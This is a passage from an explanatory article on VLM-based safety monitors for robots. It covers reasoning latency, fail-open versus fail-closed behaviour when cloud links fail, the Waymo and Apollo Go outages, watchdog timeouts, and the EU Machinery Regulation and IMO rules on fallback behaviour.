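With the larger Gemma model, the robot would recognise more dangers but move at little more than half the speed.

The rule assumes that nothing moves into the cleared space. *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (Iqbal, 2026) also accounts for moving people. In its simulated building, a language model reads signs that close corridors or works out where a delivery should go, while four pedestrians walk about and never give way. The planner predicts each pedestrian's path and surrounds it with a disc that grows with time, because later positions are less certain. It adds a similar margin around the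 robot's own path. It then tests possible braking times up to 10 seconds ahead and picks the latest one at which the robot can still stop without touching a wall or a disc.

The robot brakes at that deadline whether or not an answer has arrived, so its safety doesn't depend on a bound like *K*. When an answer arrives, the robot switches to the new route only if that route passes the same check before the planned switch time.

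In Iqbal's 81,000 simulated missions, the robot never hit a wall or a person while it was moving. On the sign task, with the model running on a desktop GPU and its reasoning limited to 256 tokens, the robot had 64% fewer late arrivals when it kept going until the deadline than when it stopped at once. The robot entered a closed corridor in 25% of missions when the model answered immediately and in 1% when the model reasoned fully first.

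Stopping did not always prevent contact. In the main test, pedestrians walked into the stationary robot in 23% of the missions. Real people would usually step around it, so the figure is a worst case. Reasoning about a sign took about 26 seconds on an AGX Orin, or 45 when the computer also had to process camera images. The deadlines were at most 10 seconds, so the robot probably stood still for much of that time.

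The Orin also slowed the safety check. In live runs, where the computer controlled a simulated robot in real time, the check rejected two to seven times as many new routes as in replays of the same missions. Besides timing the model, a designer therefore has to time the planner on the robot's computer.

Testing only in familiar conditions can also understate the danger of delay. *When Delay Meets Drift* (2026) tested a robot policy in 4,000 paired simulated episodes. Delay was almost harmless when the camera had the same viewpoint as in training, but became a major cause of unsafe behaviour when the viewpoint changed. The study covered only one policy and one set of tasks. A monitor is most useful in unfamiliar conditions, so its delay needs testing there too.

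### Doing the slow thinking in advance

A robot can avoid some of the waiting if the slow model runs before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system built on this idea. During normal operation, a VLM occasionally looks for places that fit a general description, such as "empty, horizontal building roofs", and the robot stores their coordinates. A language model also lists broad kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature".

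After an alarm, the robot can respond without calling the slow model. A path planner looks for a route to one of the stored places, and an embedding model compares what lies near each point of the route with the list of dangers. In a room under construction, for example, the robot could treat a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard.

Ganai and colleagues compared this fast check with reasoning models that judged each description on the spot. The scores are balanced accuracy.

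| Method | Boat (synthetic) | Road vehicle (synthetic) | Walking robot (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check with Voyage AI | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Fast check with Qwen2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Fast check with OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The best fast check beat the reasoning models in every column, but the embedding model behind it was different each time. A designer who chose Voyage AI for its synthetic results would have done worse than o3-mini on the real robot. Even Qwen2, the best choice for the real robot, missed 18% of the unsafe descriptions. The slower o4-mini missed none but flagged 30% of the safe ones.

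The stored places also go out of date. A roof that was empty when the VLM processed the image may have people on it when the alarm comes. The VLM also sometimes suggested places that were already close to people or cars. The fast check can reject a roof with people on it if the drone's object detector detects them while there is still time to fly somewhere else.

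## What goes wrong when a cloud-hosted monitor loses its network link?

If the monitor runs on a remote server, some of its answers never arrive. A fail-open robot then continues as if the monitor had found no problem, while a fail-closed robot treats a missing answer as an alarm and switches to its fallback.

The robot's software has to detect a lost link before it can respond to it. If a monitor sends a message only when something is wrong, the robot receives nothing both when the scene is safe and when the link is down. It therefore fails open, meaning it keeps operating, whether or not its designer intended that. If the monitor sends a verdict for every image, including "all clear", the software can detect the problem from a missing verdict. AESOP has a related weakness because it calls its large model only for unfamiliar scenes. If the link fails between calls, the robot doesn't find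 out until it next needs an answer, which could be an hour later.

### Five ways a link can fail

| Failure | What reaches the robot | Can it tell silence from "all clear"? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete loss, such as a router without power | Nothing, and the radio usually reports a lost connection | Yes, if it expects regular verdicts |
| Brief gap while moving between access points | Nothing for a moment, then perhaps several answers at once | Only by waiting, because a brief gap begins just like a complete loss |
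| Congestion | Answers that arrive later and later | Not from the connection status, but the age of each answer gives it away |
| Server outage | An error message, or no answer although the network works | Yes, unless the software treats an error as a harmless verdict |
| Link that looks alive | Prompt answers that are empty or describe an old image | Only by checking the content and age of each answer |

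Because some gaps are brief, designers must choose how long the robot should wait before reacting to a lost link. At 1.5 m/s, the indoor robot from the earlier sections covers 3 m in a two-second gap. If it reacts after half a second, it will stop for many gaps that would have ended by themselves, but if it waits five seconds, it will travel 7.5 m without a monitor whenever the loss is permanent.

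Congestion can do more harm than a complete loss of connection. Suppose the robot tries to send two images a second but the network can carry only one. After a minute, 60 images are waiting, so the newest will be a minute old when it reaches the monitor. The robot still receives a verdict every second, and each is correct for its image, but the image is out of date. The robot can prevent this backlog by discarding old images before sending them.

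Monitoring can fail even when the robot requires regular verdicts and the link appears to work. If the software searches each answer for the word "anomaly", it treats an empty answer from the server as normal, and the robot keeps driving. The robot also keeps driving if the camera freezes, because the monitor repeatedly approves the last good image. The timestamps described in the previous section reveal old images only if the camera sets them. If the sending program stamps each image as it goes out, a frozen image gets a new timestamp every time.

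### Comparing fail-open and fail-closed

For a fail-open robot, the important quantity is how often a hazard appears while nobody is watching:

unwatched hazards per hour = hazards per hour × share of hazards that occur while the link is down

Suppose a robot meets one relevant hazard per 1,000 operating hours and the link is down 1% of the time. If hazards and outages are unrelated, the robot meets a hazard while unmonitored about once every 100,000 hours. That is more than 11 years of continuous work for one robot, but a fleet of 1,000 would have one such event every 100 hours, or about every four days.

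A hazard that goes unwatched while the link is down may not cause an accident, since the obstacle detector still works and the robot may pass the hazard by luck. Even with a working link, a monitor with a recall of 90% misses one hazard every 10,000 hours, ten times as many as go unwatched because of link failures. The 16-bit driving monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested had a recall of 77%, which would mean a miss about every 4,400 hours. On these assumptions, improving the model would help more than improving the network.

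A fail-closed robot, which stops whenever the link drops, avoids the hazards that would otherwise go unmonitored. But it stands still for 1% of its working time, or 1,000 hours for each hazard avoided. A better network doesn't change this ratio, because it reduces the standstill and the unmonitored hazards by the same proportion.

The number of stops depends on how the downtime is divided up. The table spreads the same 1% over interruptions of different lengths.

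| Length of each interruption | Stops per 1,000 operating hours | Stops per unwatched hazard avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 18,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 minute | 600 | 60,000 |
| 12 hours | 0.8 | 83 |

With two-second gaps, the robot would stop every 3.3 minutes. If each restart took 10 seconds, it would spend 50 of every 1,000 hours restarting, five times as long as the gaps themselves. Late answers add more stops. If 98% of the monitor's answers arrived on time, as in the earlier example, a strictly fail-closed robot would stop about every 25 seconds.

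Large cloud outages are much rarer but last longer. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, took many online services down. SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025) reports that AWS disclosed the problem shortly after midnight Pacific time and said it was resolved by the afternoon Eastern time, which suggests the outage lasted about 12 hours. It may have lasted longer, because Michigan Public's *Outage at Amazon Web Services disrupts websites across the internet* (2025) reports that Amazon was still working to restore full service late that day.

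If 1,000 fail-closed robots had depended on the failed service around the clock, they would all have stopped at once and lost 12,000 working hours in total. A thousand fail-open robots would have kept working and encountered about 12 hazards in total while unmonitored. Yet 12 hours is only 0.14% of a year, so a provider could have such an outage every year and still advertise 99.8% availability.

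### When the hazard also breaks the link

The figure of 100,000 hours assumes that hazards and link failures are independent, but some events cause both. A power cut can darken a building and switch off its Wi-Fi. A fire can fill a corridor with smoke and burn through a cable. People can crowd around the robot while their phones congest the mobile network it uses.

Suppose one hazard in five comes from such an event, and the link is down half the time during these events and 1% of the time otherwise. The share of hazards that go unwatched is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 10.8%, instead of 1%. A fail-open robot meets an unwatched hazard about every 9,300 hours, and the fleet of 1,000 meets one about every nine hours. Outages now cause about as many missed hazards as a monitor with 90% recall would.

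The link may still be up 99% of the time overall, so the problem doesn't show up in its average availability. The correlation also makes fail-closed more attractive, because avoiding one unwatched hazard now takes about 93 hours of standstill instead of 1,000. The one-in-five and one-half figures are invented for the example, and a designer would have to estimate them for each site.

### San Francisco: too many questions at once

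The incidents below involved machines that depended on remote computers or remote staff. None involved a VLM monitor, but they are the closest real examples of what could happen to a fleet with a cloud-hosted monitor.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They wait until someone answers, according to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026), so they are fail-closed for that question.

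This worked for several hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. According to the filing, the cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself.

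It is hard to say how many of these stops were unnecessary. Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of them, and that only a manual review of each stop could show whether the car needed help. An operator of fail-closed robots would have the same difficulty counting false alarms.

The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from a city hearing that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. Assuming each answer takes 30 seconds, they could give 140 answers a minute. At 150 requests a minute, the queue would grow by 600 in an hour, and a new request would then wait more than four minutes. Any shared service has such a limit, including a server that runs a VLM for many robots. Delays may look normal just below the limit, but once requests exceed it, delays keep growing until the requests slow down.

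Network problems may have added to the delay. A Waymo spokesperson blamed part of it on the power cut's effect on local connectivity (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*). The later filing mentions only the number of requests, so the network's share of the delay is unclear. The power cut did reach Waymo's own buildings, so the company had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 p.m.

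The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that the waiting Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation where the power cut had started. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars.

Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a product manager as saying that Waymo can now alert its whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request human confirmation. This moves the cars towards fail-open. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the cars can usually manage without this check, but the change removes it when traffic is least predictable. The alert also has to travel over a network that the same power cut may have damaged.

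Crowds can stop a fleet even when the network works. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). KQED mentions no network failure. If the cars had also needed a remote monitor, thousands of spectators' phones could have congested the network and slowed the monitor's answers.

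### Wuhan: a whole fleet stops in traffic

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. (Caixin Global, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic officer's estimate that at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours.

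The only official explanation is a preliminary police finding of a "system failure". City officials promised to publish the results of their investigation. In early September, Baidu had still not disclosed the cause, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Several accounts point to a lost connection. FintecDaily repeats a passenger's story that customer service told them there was a network fault. A Chinese press article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states without giving a source that the cars lost contact with their cloud platform, which triggered a built-in rule to stop where they were. If this is correct, Wuhan is an example of an entire fleet failing closed.

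Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that during the breakdown, passengers' apps still showed their trips as running normally while the cars stood still. The connection may have failed while the apps kept displaying the last status they had received. Control room operators could also mistake a stopped robot for a working one if their screens don't show how old each robot's status is.

Some of the cars had stopped in the main lanes of an expressway, and other vehicles ran into them from behind. Police reported no injuries. The earlier arithmetic included only the time lost to a stop, but these stops were themselves dangerous, which can reverse the comparison. With one-minute interruptions, a fail-closed robot makes 60,000 stops to avoid one unwatched hazard, so carrying on is safer if more than one stop in 60,000 creates an equally serious hazard. With 12-hour outages, the threshold is one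 stop in 83. Stops in a corridor are unlikely to exceed either rate, but on an expressway nearly every stop may create such a hazard.

The business consequences lasted much longer than the breakdown. Apollo Go suspended service across Wuhan the next day, and passengers couldn't hail cars again until August, and then only in some outer districts. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that the company was still road-testing in one district to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

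### Warehouses and homes

An AWS crash in December 2021 also left robots in Amazon's warehouses motionless and its delivery vans idle (Lawler, 2021, *Amazon outage isn't just online*). GeekWire reports that during the October 2025 outage, an Amazon warehouse worker wrote on Reddit about staying ready for 10 hours in case the system came back. This single anonymous post doesn't mention robots, but it is consistent with the arithmetic for long outages. Stopping is a reasonable fallback in a warehouse if people stay out of the robots' way, because the main loss is time.

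Household devices failed in the same outage. Notebookcheck's *Amazon Web Services outage broke smart beds and much more* describes beds that depended on Amazon's servers and went offline with them. Unlike a bed, a home robot can run into someone. If its link fails while it is carrying a hot pan, neither continuing nor stopping in place is clearly safe.

### Why fleets fail all at once

When 1,000 robots are each out of contact 1% of the time, the size of the rescue team their operator needs depends on whether they lose their links separately or together. If each robot loses its link for a separate reason, such as a weak signal in one corner, about 10 will be out of contact at any moment, and a team that can rescue 20 at a time will nearly always be large enough. If the whole fleet depends on one server, all 1,000 may be connected 99% of the time and cut off together for the remaining 1%.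 The average is still 10, but the team would have to be 50 times larger to rescue every robot at once during an outage.

Support lines have the same limit. The screen in the Wuhan passenger's car showed a wait of about five minutes for help, but nobody had come after ten. In San Francisco, the emergency management department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Robots that stop close together can also trap each other. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, describes robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the power cut. It suggests that an operator may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately.

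A second link or provider helps only to the extent that it fails independently of the first. Two independent links that are each down 1% of the time are both down 0.01% of the time, so a fail-open robot would meet an unwatched hazard once every 10 million hours. If a tenth of each link's downtime comes from outages that hit both at once, they are down together about 0.11% of the time, and the robot would meet an unwatched hazard about once every 930,000 hours.

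The October 2025 outage began with a faulty update to one database service in Northern Virginia, and it also cut users off from ChatGPT, which another company runs. A robot operator could therefore pay two AI companies for monitoring and still lose both services at once if they depend on the same data centre.

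## What should a robot do when its monitor falls silent, and what do safety rules require?

Even a robot with two links will sometimes lose both, so it has to detect when its monitor has gone silent and have a response ready. The usual tool is a watchdog, a timer on the robot that triggers a fallback if an expected message doesn't arrive in time.

### How the watchdog works

The monitor answers every image, including harmless ones. Each answer contains a sequence number, the time the camera took the image, and a verdict from a short fixed list. The watchdog accepts an "all clear" only if its number is higher than the last one, the verdict is on the list and the image is recent enough. Error messages, empty replies and outdated verdicts therefore count as silence, but the robot should act on a warning even if it arrives late.

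The timer has to measure the age of the newest approved image, not the time since the last message, or old verdicts arriving late over a congested link could keep resetting it. It should also run on a separate processor, such as the motor controller, because a crash of the main computer would freeze any timer running there.

A watchdog can't detect a monitor that promptly approves everything. The 4-bit driving monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested missed most hazards, but it would not have tripped a watchdog. A designer can check for this problem by occasionally sending the monitor a stored picture of a known hazard and confirming that it raises an alarm.

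### Choosing the timeout

Suppose the indoor robot from the earlier sections moves at 1.5 m/s and sends one image a second. The table uses invented but plausible delays and assumes that a late answer also delays the ones behind it, so each answer that misses the limit can cause a false timeout. The last column shows how far the robot travels between the last approved image and the start of braking when the link really fails. That interval is the one second until the next image plus the full time limit for its answer.

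| Longest wait for an answer | Answers that take longer | False timeouts per hour, at most | Distance travelled unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 1% | 36 | 3.0 m |
| 2 s | 0.1% | 3.6 | 4.5 m |
| 5 s | 0.01% | 0.36 | 9.0 m |
| 10 s | 0.001% | 0.036 | 16.5 m |

If each false timeout wastes ten seconds, a one-second limit loses six minutes per hour and a two-second limit loses 36 seconds. Two seconds looks reasonable, but only if the last verdict covers enough space. With that limit, the robot needs 5.1 m to travel unwatched and then brake. If the verdict covers only 3 m ahead, the robot has to slow to 0.93 m/s or use a shorter limit.

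False timeouts become rarer if the robot can use a newer answer that arrives before a late one. With the two-second limit, a false timeout would then also require the next answer to take more than a second. If the delays were independent, false timeouts would happen about once every 28 hours instead of 3.6 times an hour. Network delays tend to come in clusters, so the true rate is probably between these figures.

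A designer can also set two limits, so that the robot slows to 0.5 m/s after one second without an answer and stops after five. It would then slow down up to 36 times an hour but stop only about once every three hours. After a real failure, it would travel 5.3 m unwatched instead of 9.0 m.

Rare delays are hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is late, a designer needs about 3,000 independent answers with none late. At one answer a second, that takes 50 minutes, but a test run while the network is quiet doesn't measure delays at the busiest time of day.

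### What the robot can do instead of stopping

Stopping is the simplest response, and slowing down is often the next best. The robot's own sensors still detect obstacles, so it can keep moving slowly enough for them to prevent a serious collision. They won't recognise a spill or a warning sign, but a slow robot does less damage and gives people nearby more time to react.

A small onboard monitor can take over part of the job. AESOP's fast detector, for example, would still flag many unusual scenes. But without the large model to assess its alarms, the robot would have to treat each one as real, so it would stop more often.

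Some robots should finish the current motion and refuse new tasks. An arm lowering a box can put it down, and a drone about to land can land. Finishing needs a strict time limit, because a task such as "clean the building" could otherwise keep the robot working unmonitored for hours.

The robot can also call a person, but it can't depend on a quick answer. Christensen and colleagues cite a survey on merchant ships in which people needed minutes to respond and understand the situation. They also cite an experiment in which operators did worse with three vessels than with one. The call may also have to go over the link that has just failed, so the robot has to begin its fallback before anyone replies.

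When the link returns, the robot should wait for several verdicts to arrive on time before it speeds up again. Otherwise, a connection that keeps dropping and recovering would make the robot start and stop repeatedly.

### Where stopping is dangerous

A wheeled warehouse robot is stable when it stands still, and its brakes can hold it without power. Other machines need to keep working to stay safe.

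| Machine | What a sudden stop does | Safer response |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled warehouse robot | Blocks an aisle | Brake and signal for help |
| Drone | Falls if the rotors stop | Hover briefly, then land at a prepared site |
| Walking humanoid | Falls over in mid-step | Finish the step, stand, then sit or kneel |
| Arm holding a load | May drop the load or trap a person | Keep its grip and lower the load |
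| Car in a traffic lane | Becomes an obstacle | Slow down and leave the lane |

A drone that switches off its rotors at a height of 10 m hits the ground after 1.4 seconds at about 50 km/h. Hovering avoids the fall but drains the battery, and the drone may still need its cameras to find a clear place to land.

A humanoid's balance controller has to keep running whatever happens to the monitor, because even standing still takes continuous small corrections. A walking humanoid is always partly falling forward, and it falls if its joints freeze before its next foot lands. In a simple model of balance, a robot moving at 1 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground has to place that foot about 0.3 m ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest.

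Industrial arms usually have brakes that lock the joints when the power fails, but a suction gripper can drop what it is holding. An arm that locks while pressing someone's hand against a table will keep pressing. A car that stops in traffic can be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 m to stop. The robotaxis that stopped on the expressway in Wuhan show what can happen when drivers don't have that distance. To reach the roadside, the car has to keep driving without its monitor, so its ordinary driving software must be safe enough for that stretch.

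### The EU's rules for machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers factory arms and warehouse robots, but excludes road vehicles, seagoing ships and aircraft that fall under other EU law. Under the regulation, no hazardous situation may arise when a wireless connection is lost or when the network is interrupted or restored, so a robot must not start moving unexpectedly when it reconnects.

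The regulation requires a form of watchdog for remote-controlled machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a time the manufacturer must specify. Protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command, which amounts to failing closed. But the machine must not drop anything it is holding. The regulation allows the motors to stay powered during a stop if the control system monitors the standstill, so an arm can stop without letting go.

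Separate rules require autonomous mobile machines to have, where relevant, a supervisory function through which a person receives information remotely and can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate while this function is inactive. The supervisor is a person, so a VLM can't fill the role, but it could generate the alerts that the supervisor must receive about dangerous situations. If that VLM fell silent, the supervisory function might be incomplete and the machine might have to stop.

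The same rules require the machine's control system to carry out its safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives orders. The machine must also either work in an enclosed, protected zone or detect people, animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. These requirements would be difficult to meet with a monitor that runs only in the cloud.

According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), machinery no longer falls directly under the EU AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, because of an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards developed for the AI Act.

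Trade unions fear a gap in protection. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. They argue that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. EUROGIP points out that the general safety requirements still apply in full. These already require some autonomous machines to record the data behind software safety decisions and keep it for a year. However, the record is only for proving compliance to national authorities, so the forklift driver might never see it.

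### Rules for ships and drones

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is non-mandatory, applies only to cargo ships and takes effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version should follow on 1 January 2032.

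The text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) covers degraded operation in more detail than the Machinery Regulation does. A ship that leaves the conditions it was designed for should enter a predefined, testable fallback state that its designers have assessed for risk. If the risk assessment calls for it, the ship should have more than one independent fallback state available at all times. It should also notify its crew and remote operators.

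The Code covers weak connections as well as lost ones. Operators should monitor the link against stated requirements and have measures ready for poor performance, including a fallback state where necessary. A single failure should not reduce the link's capacity, and the most important data should get priority when capacity drops. Engines and electrical systems should tolerate a lost connection, and the ship should be able to drop anchor by itself. The fallback has to work without help from shore, because a person there can't override the ship when the link is down.

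Delegated Regulation 2019/945 requires many small drones sold in the EU to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost control link or end the flight with less danger to others. The American rules for small drones, known as Part 107, more generally require the pilot to ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if the pilot loses control of it for any reason. Both rules concern control of the aircraft, and neither prescribes a response if a drone loses its cloud monitor while the pilot's link still works.

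### Why a VLM is hard to certify

A safety function protects people, such as an emergency stop or a scanner that halts a robot when someone comes close. The ISO 13849 standard grades the control systems behind these functions from performance level a to e. Industrial robots typically need level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Suppose again that a robot meets one relevant hazard per 1,000 hours. To miss fewer than one per million hours, its monitor would need a recall above 99.9%. The 16-bit driving monitor reached 77%. Demonstrating 99.9% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 varied hazards with no misses, and the test by Runwal and colleagues had 66 hazards. A change to the model, prompt or quantization could invalidate the result. The comparison is loose because the standard's failure rate mainly concerns hardware faults, whereas a VLM can misread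 an image on a working computer. A second copy protects against a broken computer, but it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

The shared network is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because factories already send safety signals over ordinary networks. The messages are numbered and timed, and the receiver stops the machine if one is missing. A bad connection therefore reduces working time but doesn't remove the protection. This works for a warehouse robot, but stopping a drone or a car because of a false timeout can itself create a hazard.

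Using a model behind an API is also a problem because the provider may change it without the robot manufacturer's knowledge. The Machinery Regulation requires a machine to identify the installed software needed for its safe operation and to record changes to that software. It also puts safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest category, which requires assessment by an independent body. It is unclear whether a VLM whose weights are fixed after training belongs in that category. As of August 2026, EUROGIP reported that the regulation's harmonised standards on AI were not yet available.

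For now, a VLM can more realistically serve as an additional layer. The manufacturer then has to show that the robot is acceptably safe without it, and can't use the monitor to justify a higher speed or a smaller safety distance. The monitor may signal the robot to slow down or stop, but it must not switch off a protective device. The robot can keep running when the monitor falls silent (failing open), which avoids most of the lost working time.

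### Does an uncertified monitor still reduce risk?

Supporters of such monitors can argue that a monitor can be useful without being certified. One with 77% recall would catch about three in four hazards that the robot's other systems can't recognise. If a manufacturer leaves it out because it falls short of a standard, the robot will miss all of those hazards.

The main objection is that people may come to rely on the monitor. Suppose an attentive worker catches 90% of these hazards alone. Adding a monitor that catches 77% improves on this only if the worker still catches at least 57% of the rest. If the worker's attention drops and they catch only 50%, the two together catch 88.5%, slightly less than the attentive worker alone. During an outage, the less attentive worker misses 50% of the hazards instead of 10%. In Ståhl and Romani's forklift example, the driver brakes in time because they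 are still watching.

These percentages are invented, and the argument is weaker where nobody was watching the robot before, as in a warehouse that runs overnight without staff. Even there, a manager might raise the robots' speed or send them into new areas because they have a monitor. Operators can limit this reliance on the monitor by keeping the speeds and staffing they would use without it, showing clearly when it is offline, and switching it off during some supervised shifts to see whether people still notice hazards.

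Staff reliance on the monitor could also affect its legal status. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. It also requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. If staff predictably stop watching the robot because it has a monitor, the manufacturer will find it harder to argue that the monitor has no safety function.
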